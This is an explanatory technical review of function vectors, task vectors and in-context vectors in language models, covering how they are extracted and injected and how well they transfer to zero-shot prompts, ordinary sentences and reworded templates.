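# Function vectors and in-context vectors: where they transfer, when they can be added together, and where they fail

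## What function vectors, task vectors and in-context vectors are

A function vector is a list of a few thousand numbers that a researcher copies out of a language model while the model works through examples of a task. When the researcher adds those numbers to the model's internal calculations on a different text, the model often performs the same task there, even if the new text contains no examples. Two groups reported this effect independently in October 2023. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) coined the name in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, and Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) studied a close relative, which they called a task vector, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. Liu and colleagues proposed another relative, the in-context vector, at about the same time. All three are steering vectors, which are vectors that someone adds to a model's activations (its internal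 numerical states) at run time to change its behaviour.

Researchers study these vectors partly to control models, since adding a vector takes far less computation than retraining and uses no room in the prompt, and partly to learn how models represent tasks. For both purposes, it matters whether a vector still works outside the prompts that produced it, such as in an ordinary sentence, a multiple-choice question or French. It also matters whether two vectors can be added to produce a compound task, and whether some tasks don't fit into a single vector at all. Nearly all the evidence on these questions comes from open models with roughly 6 to 70 billion parameters, because the method requires access to a model's internal states.

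### The parts of the model that matter

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It does this through a stack of layers. GPT-J, the open 6-billion-parameter model that Todd and colleagues used for most of their tests, has 28 layers, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, has 80. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-J this vector holds 4,096 numbers.

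Each layer adds the output of a multilayer perceptron, a small network that treats every position separately, and the outputs of several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another. For the last token of a prompt, the state after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j} a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of the perceptron and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$ in that layer. The last token matters most because the model computes its next word from the final state at that position. The sum also makes the method possible. Every head writes its output into the same space, so a researcher can record one head's contribution, average it over many prompts and add it back somewhere else.

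In-context learning is the ability of a model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →", a capable model continues with "light", although the prompt contains no instruction to find antonyms. Each input-output pair is a demonstration, and "dark" is the query. A prompt with only the query ("dark →") is a zero-shot prompt, and it gives the model no particular reason to produce an antonym.

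### How to extract a function vector

In a crude first test, Todd and colleagues averaged the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average to the same position of a zero-shot prompt. When they did this at layer 12, GPT-J produced the right antonym about a quarter of the time. The averaged state evidently contained some information about the task, along with much else, so they looked for the attention heads that had put it there.

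Their procedure starts with a set $P_t$ of prompts for a task $t$, each with ten demonstrations and a query. Only prompts on which the model ranks the correct answer first go into the set. They run the model on 100 of these and average the output of every head at the last token:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Averaging should wash out whatever belongs to particular words and leave what antonym prompts have in common.

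The next step tests which of these averages matter, and for that the researchers need prompts on which the model does badly. They take prompts of the same kind and shuffle the outputs among the inputs, for instance "hot → night, up → cold, day → down, dark →". A shuffled-label prompt still displays the layout and the sort of word that counts as an answer, but its pairs no longer show the task. (The corruption is imperfect, since a model can guess some tasks from the wrong labels.) While the model processes such a prompt $\tilde p$, they replace the output of a single head with its average from the intact prompts, leave everything else alone, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises. This is the head's causal indirect effect:

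$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$ after the prompt $\tilde p$. If "light" has probability 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.15 after the replacement, that head's effect is 0.05.

A head's average indirect effect is the mean of this quantity over 25 shuffled prompts per task, then over all the tasks in the test set (18 for GPT-J). The strongest head scores only about 0.053 in GPT-J and about 0.037 in Llama 2 70B, so no head restores a task on its own, and most have almost no effect. The influential heads are mainly in the early-middle and middle layers. At the last token, they attend mostly to the outputs of the demonstrations, which are "cold", "down" and "night" in the antonym prompt.

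The heads with the highest averages form a set $\mathcal{A}$. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their mean outputs on that task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Every task uses the same set of heads, so the antonym vector and the country-to-capital vector differ only in the averages that are summed. This is reasonable to the extent that the same heads matter for every task, and in GPT-J the ranking of heads does look fairly consistent across tasks. The size of the set is a judgement call. In GPT-J, the benefit of adding heads levels off at around ten for most of the 18 tasks, though some tasks keep improving. For larger models, Todd and colleagues scaled the number roughly in proportion to the total, and in every case the set is about 2 or 3 per cent of the model's heads.

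| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in the sum | Layer of injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 28 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 32 | 32 | 20 | 11 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 40 | 40 | 50 | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 44 | 64 | 50 | 15 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 80 | 64 | 100 | 26 |

### Injection, and why the layer matters

To use the vector, a researcher adds it to the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of a new prompt, and lets the remaining layers run as usual:

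$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$$

Todd and colleagues found that adding the function vector at a layer about one third of the way up works well in practice. The vector sums the outputs of heads from several layers. They justify adding it at a single layer by arguing that nearby layers share a common space, and other researchers have swapped adjacent layers with little change in the output. They also tried adding each head's average output at that head's own layer. On zero-shot prompts in GPT-J, this matched the single injection on most of six tasks, but did worse on English-to-French translation and better on putting verbs into the past tense.

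Adding a function vector has the strongest effect in the early and middle layers, and almost none beyond about two thirds of the way through the model. In Llama 2 70B the effect drops after layer 48 of 80, and the drop is steepest in the largest models. This suggests that the later layers have to process the vector for it to work. If it only pushed the output towards certain words, which is the simplest account, it should work about as well when added in the later layers, because the residual stream carries anything added to it through to the end. Todd and colleagues interpret the vector as triggering a procedure the model already has, rather than carrying out the task itself.

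One of their two further arguments uses the antonym task. If adding a fixed offset to the embedding of "big" (the vector that stands for the word) gave the embedding of "small", the same offset would also have to turn "small" back into "big", since opposites run both ways. Adding it twice would then lead back to the start, which is possible only if the offset is zero. A function vector makes GPT-J produce opposites in both directions, so it cannot be acting as a fixed offset between word embeddings.

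The other argument comes from decoding the vector, or passing it straight to the model's output step to see which tokens it makes most likely. The country-to-capital vector decodes to Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, and the antonym vector to "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy". Todd and colleagues then built a substitute vector that decodes to the same probabilities for the top 100 tokens. For antonyms, the substitute had almost no effect. A substitute matched on the whole vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens recovered most of the antonym effect, but only about a third of the country-to-capital effect. Matching the top tokens is therefore not enough to rebuild a function vector, though those tokens are clearly related to what the vector does.

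This doesn't settle the mechanism. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that an injected task vector works like a single demonstration blended from the original ones. Their proposal leads to specific predictions about which tasks should fail.

### Task vectors and in-context vectors

A task vector in the sense of Hendel and colleagues involves no search for heads. It is the whole residual-stream state at the last token, taken at one layer $L$. They write a prompt with demonstrations $S$, followed by a dummy query $x'$ and an arrow, and record the state of that last arrow:

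$$\theta = h_L([S, x', \rightarrow])$$

For antonyms, the prompt might be "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, big →", where "big" is the dummy query. The state at the last arrow depends on the word before it, so if that word were the real query, the recorded state might contain the answer as well as the task. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking the model's attention to the query, but that worked poorly.

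They then run the model on only the real query and an arrow, "dark →", and replace the arrow's state at layer $L$ with $\theta$. Todd and colleagues instead add their vector to the existing state. Because the replacement discards the old state, any token could be used in place of the arrow. It also leaves the last position with no information about "dark" at layer $L$, so the later layers have to get this information from the word's own position through attention.

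The procedure follows from the hypothesis that, during in-context learning, the lower layers first compress the demonstrations into $\theta$ without using the query, and the upper layers then apply $\theta$ to the query without using the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues chose the layer $L$ by accuracy on a development set, and accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in models of quite different depths. A single prompt is enough to make a task vector. When they made 50 per task in LLaMA 7B, with different demonstrations and dummy queries each time, the vectors formed a distinct cluster for each task.

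The term "task vector" can mislead because Ilharco and colleagues had already used it for directions in a model's weight space when Hendel and colleagues knowingly borrowed it for activations. Todd and colleagues began with a simple average of activations that closely resembles Hendel and colleagues' task vector, and in their comparison it did far worse than the sum of selected attention heads' outputs. This does not show that task vectors work less well, because Todd and colleagues added the average to the existing hidden state, whereas Hendel and colleagues replace that state.

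An in-context vector is computed from paired texts, such as a toxic sentence and its polite rewrite. It is the average or the principal direction of the differences between the model's activations on the two texts in each pair. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) add the in-context vector at every layer and every token position, whereas they add a function vector at one layer.

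### One name, several recipes

Later papers use "function vector" for objects that differ from $v_t$, sometimes slightly and sometimes completely. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) stays close to the original and sums the outputs of the heads with the highest indirect effect. However, it ranks the heads on prompts in several formats (open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, multiple-choice), while Todd and colleagues used only open-ended English. It also multiplies the vector by a strength $\alpha$ before adding it, and reports the best $\alpha$ and number of heads for each model. *Steering off Course* (2025) also scales the vector, varies the number of heads between 2 and 16 in models of up to 14 billion parameters and between 2 and 64 in larger ones, and searches every layer for the best one to inject at.

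Researchers disagree about whether to use a multiplier. Brumley and colleagues otherwise follow the original method, but when they varied the strength of function vectors, the model's output became incoherent.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, departs furthest. He drops the head selection and defines the function vector as a plain difference of mean activations, so that for task $t$, template $k$ (the fixed wording around the input) and layer $\ell$

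$$FV_{t,k,\ell} = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell^{(\mathrm{pos})}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell^{(\mathrm{neg})}]$$

where the first mean runs over 15 inputs with demonstrations and the second over 15 zero-shot prompts. He injects the result at the layer from which he took it, with strengths from 0.5 to 5, and the best layers turn out to be 2 to 8 in models with 32 or 42 layers.

That is well below one third of the depth. A difference of states at layer 5 can contain only what the layers up to the fifth have added. In Llama 2, the heads that make up $v_t$ lie mostly in the middle of the stack. If the same holds for the newer models that Nadaf tested, his vectors leave out most of the components that Todd and colleagues used to build theirs. A result about one kind of vector may well hold for the other, but this needs to be tested.

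Task vectors have variants too. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) cites Hendel and colleagues' definition but collects the vector from 100 prompts, each containing 60 examples and ending in an equals sign, and patches it in at that sign. In this report, "function vector" means the sum $v_t$ over selected heads unless stated otherwise.

### How researchers score a vector

Todd and colleagues count an answer as correct when the model's most probable next token matches the first token of the expected answer, so "Pret" would count for Pretoria. For ordinary sentences, they let the model write several tokens, five in most tests, and look for the right word anywhere among them.

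For most of their results, Todd and colleagues test a vector only on queries that the model already answers correctly when it sees ten demonstrations. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 antonyms right with ten demonstrations, and 45 of those 60 right with the vector alone. The reported accuracy is 75 per cent, although those 45 are fewer than half of the original queries. This accuracy is best read as the share of the model's in-context ability that the vector recovers. The filter seems to inflate the results little in GPT-J, where accuracy fell only slightly on a few tasks when Todd and colleagues removed it. Filtered and unfiltered accuracy could differ more for a model or task with weak in-context performance.

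Other studies measure success differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable with these. Hendel and colleagues consider only single-token answers and compare a task vector's accuracy with the model's accuracy with and without demonstrations. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses the same comparison to decide whether a task vector has formed, requiring accuracy close to in-context accuracy and above zero-shot accuracy. Brumley and colleagues require the first word of the output to match. Nadaf accepts the answer as a substring of the output for most tasks and reports the best result over all layers and strengths, which favours the vector compared with fixing a layer in advance. *Steering off Course* reports how much of the model's performance with five examples the vector recovers, giving both the peak and the average over layers. Opiełka and colleagues mainly measure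 the change in the probability of the right answer, which can be large even when another word remains more likely.

Top-token accuracy can also miss an effect. With the English-to-French vector added, GPT-J still fails to translate "wolf", but "lou", the beginning of the correct "loup", is among the tokens whose log probability rises most. A vector with a low score may have moved the model towards the task, but not far enough to change its top token.

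## Moving a vector into prompts without examples and into ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues extracted all their function vectors from prompts with ten question-and-answer demonstrations followed by a query. To test how well the vectors transfer, they added them to prompts that were progressively less like the originals: first shuffled-label prompts, then zero-shot prompts, then ordinary sentences, which have neither demonstrations nor a question. They published the results in 2023, using models that are now old, namely GPT-J (2021), GPT-NeoX (2022) and Llama 2 (2023).

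### Prompts with scrambled demonstrations, or none

The main figures are averages over six tasks: giving antonyms, capitalising words, naming a country's capital, translating English words into French, putting verbs into the past tense and making nouns plural.

| Model | Vector added | Tasks | Shuffled-label accuracy (%) | Zero-shot accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | none | 6 main tasks | 39.1 | 5.5 |
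| GPT-J | averaged residual stream | 6 main tasks | 79.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-J | function vector | 6 main tasks | 90.8 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | none | 6 main tasks | 32.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | function vector | 6 main tasks | 90.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | none | 6 main tasks | 52.3 | 8.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | function vector | 6 main tasks | 96.5 | 83.8 |
| GPT-J | function vector | 34 further tasks | 80.4 | 46.1 |
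| Llama 2 70B | function vector | 34 further tasks | 93.0 | 74.2 |

Todd and colleagues kept only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so the 57.5 per cent for GPT-J means that the vector alone recovered somewhat more than half of the model's in-context ability on these tasks. In Llama 2 70B, the vector recovered most of that ability. GPT-NeoX has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-J and did no better, so model size explains at most part of the difference.

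The shuffled-label scores are much higher, but they are a weaker test of the vector, because a shuffled-label prompt still gives the model ten words of the right kind in the right places. That is enough for GPT-J to get 39.1 per cent of the answers right without the vector, which has to supply only the relation between question and answer. Even the averaged residual stream, the crude vector Todd and colleagues started with, raises GPT-J's accuracy to 79.5 per cent on shuffled-label prompts but only to 9.5 per cent on zero-shot prompts.

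The method also favours shuffled-label prompts. Todd and colleagues ranked the attention heads by how well each one restores the right answer on this kind of prompt, so a vector built from the best heads should do well there. Zero-shot prompts are the better test of portability because they played no part in the ranking and give the model only the query and the letters "Q" and "A".

The averages over six tasks also combine very different results. In Todd and colleagues' decoding experiment, which appears to use GPT-J as well, zero-shot accuracy with function vectors on the same six tasks ranged from 83.2 per cent for naming a country's capital to 19.7 for forming the past tense, with capitalising words at 70.5 and translating into French at 44.7. French translation also stayed low in GPT-NeoX and Llama 2 70B, though accuracy was still much higher with the vector than without it. In many of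 the 34 further tasks, the answer is already in the prompt, as in picking the one fruit out of a list of animals. On a few of the others, including finding synonyms, the vector did little in GPT-J.

Later work supports the shuffled-label result. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran the test on 40 tasks with 1,000 unseen examples each. They built their vectors from the top 2 per cent of heads and added them a third of the way through each model's layers. In most models, the vector restored accuracy to the level reached with intact demonstrations. The exception was Pythia 2.8B, and they suggest that its unusually small attention heads may be the reason.

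The zero-shot result has held up less well. *Steering off Course*, which covers up to 36 models and 11 tasks, added function vectors to zero-shot prompts and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy when given five demonstrations. At settings close to Todd and colleagues' own, the vector recovered at least 90 per cent of the five-demonstration accuracy in only 20 per cent of model-task combinations, and at least half of it in 47 per cent. When the researchers also searched over the vector's strength and used up to 1,024 heads, these shares rose to 52 and 76 per cent. Hendel and colleagues' task vectors fell in between, at 35 and 69 per cent. All of these figures are generous because the researchers kept the best layer's result for each combination.

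Part of the difficulty in transferring a vector is that newer models do not always concentrate the task in a few heads. In GPT-J, two heads are nearly enough for the country-to-capital vector. In Mistral v0.3 7B, the vector has no effect until it includes 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and accuracy keeps rising up to 512.

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, could not get function vectors to trigger a task on zero-shot prompts in Gemma 3 at 4, 12 or 27 billion parameters. Task vectors did work in Gemma 3, and function vectors worked in Qwen3. Li and colleagues suspect that the residual stream in Gemma 3 grows so large that a function vector must be scaled up to have an effect, but they did not test this. The strong average effects that Todd and colleagues reported in 2023 for their chosen models are a poor guide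 to what a function vector will do in an untested one.

### Ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues ran the sentence test only on GPT-J. They put a query word in place of *x* in the opening of a sentence, such as *The word "x", means*, and let the model continue with and without the function vector. They added the vector at layer 9, first at the last token of the opening and then at every later token as the model wrote. After five new tokens (ten for capitals), a simple text search checked whether the expected answer occurred anywhere in the continuation. They built the vector from the usual question-and-answer prompts, not from sentences.

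Five of the six tasks share the same five openings. The table gives the percentage of continuations that contain the right answer when the vector is present.

| Opening of the sentence | Antonym | French | Capitalise | Past tense | Plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 55.2 | 51.2 | 94.3 | 49.3 | 82.9 |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 67.7 | 41.7 | 84.5 | 67.2 | 72.2 |
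| When I think of x, I usually | 61.1 | 19.0 | 76.1 | 16.1 | 36.0 |
| While reading a book, I came across the word "x" … it means | 46.0 | 45.6 | 97.8 | 55.8 | 81.1 |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 52.7 | 44.2 | 81.5 | 57.2 | 77.0 |

Without the vector, GPT-J rarely produces these answers. It gives the antonym in 0 to 2.7 per cent of cases, depending on the opening, the French word, past tense or plural in less than 1 per cent, and the capitalised word in 3.7 to 12.5 per cent. The vector therefore has a large effect in every cell of the table.

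The vector for capitals was tested on three different openings, in which *x* is a country. With the vector, GPT-J gave the right city in 56.7 per cent of continuations of *A couple of years ago I visited x, and*, compared with 3.9 per cent without it. The score rose from 23.2 to 70.4 per cent for *If you ever travel to x, you have to visit*, and from 7.4 to 72.4 per cent for *When you think of x,*. The 23.2 per cent is high because a capital is a natural thing to recommend to a traveller, so the vector strengthens a continuation that was already likely. For Thailand, GPT-J alone recommends the island of Koh Samui, and with the vector it recommends Bangkok. For Saint Lucia, its recommendation changes from the Pitons, a group of mountains, to Castries.

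Adding the antonym vector can make GPT-J produce an antonym even when the sentence calls for a synonym. Given *The word erroneous can be understood as a synonym for*, GPT-J continues with "wrong" without the vector. With the vector, it writes "correct" and then ends the sentence.

The last token of the opening is "for", and the antonym vector is added to the model's state at that token at layer 9. The layers above can still attend to the position of "erroneous" earlier in the sentence, but they now produce its opposite, "correct", instead of a word with a similar meaning. The vector is added again while the model generates what follows "correct", and the model writes a full stop and starts a new line. The text search finds "correct" within the first five tokens and counts a success.

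The resulting sentence is false, because "correct" is not a synonym for "erroneous". The word "synonym" is still in the prompt, about two tokens before the injection point. With another query, the vector makes GPT-J offer "heal" as a synonym for "injure". Across all queries with this opening, GPT-J gives the antonym 52.7 per cent of the time, though this figure varies more between runs than any other for antonyms, with a standard deviation of 11 points. The vector can evidently override an explicit description of a different task, as well as determine the task when the prompt leaves it open.

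The other openings show the same thing less starkly. With the vector, GPT-J writes that "limitless" means "finite" and that a dictionary defines "marriage" as "divorce". This is good evidence that the model has a portable representation of the antonym task, but using the vector to control the model's writing produces a fluent sentence with a wrong word in it.

### Spillover

With the French vector added, GPT-J often does more than translate the query. After an opening that introduces the word "link" and leads up to a synonym, it writes "lien", the right translation, and then translates the English sentence it was completing, continuing with "et le mot 'lien' peut être compris comme un synonyme". After the opening about a dictionary and the word "knight", it writes "chevalier", starts a new line and adds a French sentence about reading a book.

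The demonstrations used to create the vector paired single English words with single French ones and contained no sentences. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector captures more than the task they demonstrated. This is plausible, since a model that infers "translate into French" from word pairs may well represent it as a general switch to French.

The spillover may also come from how Todd and colleagues inject the vector. They add it at every token the model writes, which pushes each new token towards French whether or not anything is left to translate. Once the text contains a few French words, the model would also tend to continue in French without further injections. They report no test in which they inject the vector once and then leave the model alone, so it is unclear how much of the spillover comes from the vector's content and how much from the repetition.

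The Spanish vector makes the model mix English and Spanish. One continuation begins "I leído un libro y encontré la palabra", with an English pronoun before a Spanish participle, and another contains "I usually think de encontrar". Some continuations show no spillover. After "readers", for example, GPT-J gives the French "lecteurs" and then returns to English.

One example makes it unclear which text the vector causes the model to translate. GPT-J alone completes *The word "daily", means* with "every day", and with the French vector it writes "tous les jours". That is a fair translation of "daily" and the exact French for "every day", so the model may be translating either the query or the phrase it was about to write. The two translations can differ in a sentence, but they are the same in a question-and-answer prompt, because the query is the only English text there.

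The capitals vector has a milder side effect, which is that the text can become repetitive. GPT-J writes "I was in Minsk" twice in two sentences about a visit to Belarus, and it repeats that Castries is a very beautiful city when writing about Saint Lucia. Todd and colleagues picked these samples to illustrate the effect and did not measure fluency, so the samples don't show how common the repetition is. The repetition is consistent with two earlier studies, cited in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), in which steering at high strength made the text worse.

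### How robust the sentence result is

Todd and colleagues call function vectors "remarkably robust" and report that they typically work even in contexts that don't resemble the original prompts, but the test on ordinary sentences supports a narrower claim. The vectors also worked, though less consistently, in 20 differently worded question-and-answer templates.

The paper's sentences are more like the original prompts than they appear. Four of the five shared openings lead directly to a statement of what a word means, so they have a query and a slot for a related word, much as "Q" and "A" do. The fifth, *When I think of x, I usually*, could continue in almost any way, and it scores lowest on every task except antonyms. For French it scores 19.0 per cent, less than half the score of any other opening. The five-token limit may explain some of this, because the model usually has to write a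 verb phrase such as "think of" before the answer. It cannot explain all of it, because the antonym vector has the same obstacle and still scores 61.1 per cent.

Todd and colleagues also built each opening around a single query, the only word the vector could plausibly act on. A paragraph of a novel or a news report contains dozens of nouns and verbs, and nothing marks one of them as the query. An antonym vector added at the end of such a paragraph might produce the opposite of the last noun, of the main subject, or of the word the model was about to write. The sentence test does not show which of these would happen.

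The answers are also short. For the antonym task, Todd and colleagues kept only pairs in which each word is a single token. They made the translation task harder by removing words that look alike in English and French, but its expected answers are still single words.

The text search has to be lenient because GPT-J often opens a quotation mark before it gives the definition, so a rule that checked only the first new token would reject good answers. However, the search doesn't check the rest of the continuation. After the opening about travel, GPT-J's continuation with the capitals vector recommends Rome and adds that Rome is "the largest city in the world", which counts as a success. A French word followed by a sentence that switches abruptly between languages also counts.

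The search can also miss good answers, because it looks for one expected word. For "advertisement", the data set expects "publicité", but the tokens whose probability the French vector raises most include "ann" and "annon", the beginnings of "annonce", which is also correct. A grader that reads the whole answer would avoid both kinds of error. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) uses such a grader for a different test, in which ChatGPT-5 rates a model's answers out of ten for correctness under several kinds of task vector. Todd and colleagues did not grade their sentences this way.

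The lenient search complicates the comparison between the sentence results and the zero-shot results. The zero-shot test injects the vector once and requires the first token of the answer to be the model's top choice immediately. The sentence test gives the model five tokens to produce the answer and injects the vector at each one. Todd and colleagues describe the two as on a par, and for most tasks the sentence scores are similar or better. The past-tense score, for example, rises from 19.7 per cent on zero-shot prompts to between 49.3 and 67.2 per cent with four of the five sentence openings. But a vector that scored the same on both tests would probably have done worse in the sentence under the zero-shot rule.

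### Longer outputs

Li and colleagues ran a harder test on Gemma 3 and Qwen3, in which the vector is injected only once and the answer is several words long. They used Hendel and colleagues' recipe, overwriting the state of the last colon before the answer with a task vector from a prompt with eight demonstrations. Some tasks repeat one operation three times, as in turning "fall, everybody, intact" into "rise, nobody, broken". Others transform a whole list, such as by reversing its order. Mixed tasks require a different operation for each word, so "upper, Greece, artists" should become "lower, Athens, artistes". Li and colleagues scored each word of the answer separately, by exact match.

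Accuracy was substantially lower than on tasks with short answers, and on many tasks it fell from one word of the answer to the next. In some of the tasks that repeat one operation or rearrange a list, however, the vector led the model to produce the whole answer correctly. Accuracy was worst on the mixed tasks, where the model did the first part and then failed on the rest. With the example above, it would tend to give "lower" and fail on Athens. To rule out that the model couldn't do the task, Li and colleagues followed the decline only on queries that the model answers completely when it sees the eight demonstrations.

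Li and colleagues then looked for the rest of the task at the comma, which the model writes before each new answer in a mixed task. They copied the comma's state from a prompt with demonstrations onto the matching comma in the zero-shot answer, and the next word was then correct in 20 to 46 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When they copied the colon's state onto the comma instead, the next word was correct in less than 0.5 per cent of cases in every model. With either method, accuracy on later words stayed below 2 per cent. The model seems to form each part of the task just before using it, so a vector taken at the colon contains mainly the first part.

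The fading also occurs without overwriting the state. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment in Qwen3 by adding function vectors to the existing state, and the model again stopped performing the mixed tasks after the first part.

Together with the spillover in GPT-J, this suggests a trade-off. Injecting the vector once may affect only one answer, while injecting it at every token makes the effect last but may also change words that should stay the same. Li and colleagues recommend re-establishing the task at the boundaries between its parts. For a single French word in an English sentence, that would mean injecting the vector where the word belongs and then stopping. However, the two studies use different models, tasks and kinds of vector, and neither compares the two ways of injecting on the same text. Li and colleagues also caution that their tasks are simple and that the pattern may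 not hold in natural language, where the boundaries between tasks are often unclear.

No one appears to have rerun Todd and colleagues' sentence test on a newer model or extended it to passages written for other purposes, though such a study may well exist. In the closest work, *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) extracted vectors from examples that do and do not show a given style preference, then used them to steer summaries and emails by Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Steering worked far better for some preferences than for others, and its effect could weaken when they moved a vector from the examples to the writing tasks. This result bears on function vectors only by analogy, because a style preference applies to a whole text and an antonym to one word.

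## Moving a vector to differently worded prompts

Todd and colleagues tested vectors on zero-shot prompts that had no demonstrations but kept the template, so the query still followed "Q:" and the answer still followed "A:". To be useful on other people's prompts, a vector needs to work without those labels.

### Twenty templates on GPT-J

Todd and colleagues built the vectors from "Q: … A:" prompts as before and added them at layer 9 to prompts in 20 other templates. Some of these use different labels, such as "Input:" and "Output:", "text:" and "label:", or "x:" and "f(x):". Others put an arrow between the query and the answer, or change little more than capitalization and line breaks. None contains a word for the task, so GPT-J has to infer it from the vector or, on shuffled-label prompts, partly from the scrambled demonstrations. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over the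 same six tasks as before.

| Template | Zero-shot, no vector | Zero-shot, with vector | Shuffled-label, no vector | Shuffled-label, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("Q: … A:") | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| 20 others | 6.2 ± 4.3 | 40.0 ± 16.7 | 32.3 ± 12.8 | 76.2 ± 13.8 |

On zero-shot prompts, the vector adds 52 points to GPT-J's accuracy in the original template and about 34 points in the others, so its effect shrinks by roughly a third. On shuffled-label prompts the effect shrinks by only about 15 per cent, presumably because ten words of the right kind still help, whatever labels surround them. Todd and colleagues describe the two rows as similar, despite the higher variance in the second, but this overstates the similarity for zero-shot prompts.

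The spread is harder to interpret, because the paper does not define the figures after the ± signs. For the original template, they are standard deviations over five random seeds, and the zero-shot figure is only 1.7 points, so random seeds could hardly account for 16.7. If the larger figure is the standard deviation between templates, a template one standard deviation below the average reaches only 23 per cent, and the original "Q: … A:" template is about one above it, which makes it one of the better ones. In that case, some wordings remove more than half of the vector's effect. If the figure also includes differences between tasks, which were large in the original template too, the templates vary less than this. Part of the variation also comes from the model, since GPT-J's accuracy on shuffled-label prompts varies by 12.8 points when no vector is present.

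### Eight wordings for each of twelve tasks

The 20 templates change only the labels and spacing around the query, and most end in a colon, as the original does. People usually ask for an antonym or a capital city with a phrase or a question. Nadaf tested such prompts in his April 2026 preprint, writing eight templates for each of 12 tasks, two in each of four styles. The templates for capitals include the ordinary phrase "The capital of *x* is", the code-like "capital(*x*) =", the question "What is the capital of *x*?" and the formal "Capital city identification: *x* has capital".

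For each of 12 tasks and eight templates, he used his difference-of-means method to extract a vector from prompts with five demonstrations each. He then added the vector to 50 zero-shot prompts in the same template and 50 in each of the other seven. This gives 56 ordered pairs of different source and target templates per task, or 672 pairs per model and 4,032 across the six models. The models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B v0.3.

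Same-template accuracy is a vector's accuracy in the template it came from, and transfer accuracy is its accuracy in the other templates. The table gives both as percentages for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, along with the model's accuracy without a vector.

| Task | No vector | Five demonstrations, no vector | Vector, same template | Vector, other templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 45 | 88 | 84.5 | 88.7 |
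| Antonym | 46 | 76 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Past tense | 50 | 96 | 89.2 | 79.3 |
| English to Spanish | 56 | 86 | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Country to capital | 8 | 84 | 66.5 | 63.2 |
| Colour of an object | 3 | 49 | 35.7 | 36.5 |
| Writing in upper case | 7 | 86 | 41.3 | 34.8 |
| First letter of a word | 17 | 26 | 35.7 | 34.0 |
| Synonym | 20 | 58 | 35.7 | 31.6 |

The other three tasks are naming a thing's category, spelling a word backwards and reversing a phrase's sentiment. Their same-template accuracy in this model is below 10 per cent, the minimum Nadaf sets for studying transfer.

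Rewording the prompt lowers these vectors' accuracy only slightly on average. The mean drop over tasks that pass the 10 per cent threshold is 4.3 points in this model and ranges from 1.9 (Gemma, instruction-tuned) to 5.8 (Mistral, base) across the six models. On Gemma, the plural vector is almost perfectly accurate in every template.

However, every template already contains at least one word that points to the task, such as "antonym", "capital" or "Spanish", and without any vector Llama gets about half of the antonyms, translations, past tenses and plurals right. A fair measure of transfer is therefore how much of the vector's gain over this baseline remains in other templates. For English to Spanish, the vector raises accuracy from 56 to 83 per cent in its own template but only to 66 per cent in the others, so about a third of the gain remains. For antonyms and plurals, the full gain remains.

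The country-to-capital task is better evidence for portability than antonyms, because accuracy is only 8 per cent without the vector and still reaches 63 per cent with it after a change of template. Even here, the vector might mainly make the model reply with a bare name instead of starting a sentence about the country, since the prompt contains the word "capital" and Llama clearly knows the capitals, getting 84 per cent right after five demonstrations. Nadaf's extraction method makes this more likely, because the prompts with and without demonstrations both name the task, and subtracting one from the other removes much of what the name contributes. He finds that accuracy without a vector correlates strongly with accuracy under steering (r = 0.73 to 0.87 across the models), and concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has. Templates that don't name the task would provide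 a much stronger test, and Todd and colleagues' result on GPT-J suggests that the losses would be larger.

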